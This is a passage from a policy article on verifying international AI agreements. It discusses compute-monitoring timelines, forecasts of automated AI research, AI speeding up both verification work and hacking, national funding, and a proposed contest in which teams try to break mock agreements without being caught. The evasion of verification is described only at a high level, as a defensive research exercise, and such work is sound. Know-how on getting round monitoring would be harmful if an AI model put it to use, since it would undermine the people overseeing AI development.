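| Strong security inside AI chips | 3–5 years | 35- to 380-fold | 1,000- to 100,000-fold |

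At the faster rate, if a model can do 27 hours of work today, its successor in one year would do about seven working weeks, and its successor in three years would do more than 13 working years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a model that handles tasks 1,000 times as long is not 1,000 times as dangerous. But a government that ordered a three-year verification programme today would be planning for AI very different from the AI its engineers could test now.

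IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while METR used a simple model to estimate that more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks would be automated in 2032. If serious work on verification began now, a few key data centres could be ready by the end of 2027, and a system on Plan A's scale by the end of 2029. The data centres would be ready in time on either forecast, but the larger system would be too late if the company leaders are right.

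Serious work has mostly not begun, and each year of delay pushes every projected date back by a year. Friedman notes that Plan A itself rates core tasks, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track.

Governments could start with human inspectors, who need little new technology. AI Frontiers proposes going further and putting them inside AI companies, where they would also learn most of the companies' secrets. The less time governments have to develop discreet checks, the more an agreement has to rely on intrusive ones like this, which require more political will.

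### Using AI to speed up the research

The same progress could help people developing verification methods. IFP describes a trial in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. Given five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. By what IFP calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, so such help could make a large difference.

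AI would probably help most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as recognising training from power readings or producing cryptographic proofs faster. It would do less to speed up making devices, installing them in working data centres, or running them long enough to learn how often systems fail when no one is cheating. Suppose a programme needs 18 months for design and software and another 18 for manufacture, installation and trials. Making the first half ten times faster would shorten the programme from 36 months to about 20.

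AI would help attackers as well. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months, so equipment that survives a red team in 2027 might not survive one in 2029. Defenders can use AI to find the flaws first, but they must then repair devices that may already be sealed inside a rival's buildings. The two sides would also have to trust the AI that helped design the equipment. Chinese engineers might not accept a security device designed by an American company's model unless they could check every part themselves.

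### What governments and funders are doing

Most of the public money in these plans goes to AI safety and security in general. The British government says its latest budget provides another £500 million for purposes including advanced AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence, and the protection of schools and hospitals. Australia has given its AI Safety Institute A$29.9 million over four years, but the Lowy Institute notes that this body has no explicit mandate for verification.

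A Lowy Institute article proposes that Australia fund a research programme on verification and invite data-centre operators to test the equipment. Australia has no leading AI company to favour, it hosts 21 of the nuclear test ban's monitoring facilities, and in 1996 it rescued that treaty by taking the blocked text to the UN General Assembly. China would not see an American ally as neutral, so the article proposes that Australia contribute to an international body rather than act as the sole inspector.

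IFP has the most detailed plan for the United States. It recommends a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders to set goals, award grants and build places to test equipment. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, would help lead the consortium. Most small research teams cannot afford their own test hardware, because one rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.

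The consortium would also run a contest. Each team would get a cluster drawing less than a megawatt, enough for up to about 1,000 H100s, and would sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught or by proving that another team had broken one. This would test verification against people with a reason to cheat, which few experiments have done. IFP would then have the consortium build a complete verifiable data centre for American intelligence agencies and other skilled teams to attack. Separate government research programmes would pay for prototypes and basic science.

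These are recommendations, and IFP does not give a total cost for the verification work. It proposes at least $84 million a year for all of CAISI's activities. That is less than half of the roughly $200 million a year, in today's prices, that the United States spent on seismology alone after the test-ban talks of 1958 and 1959.

The US government funded that research during negotiations over a test ban, and no comparable AI negotiations are under way. IFP recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures alongside joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability. In November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping humans in command.
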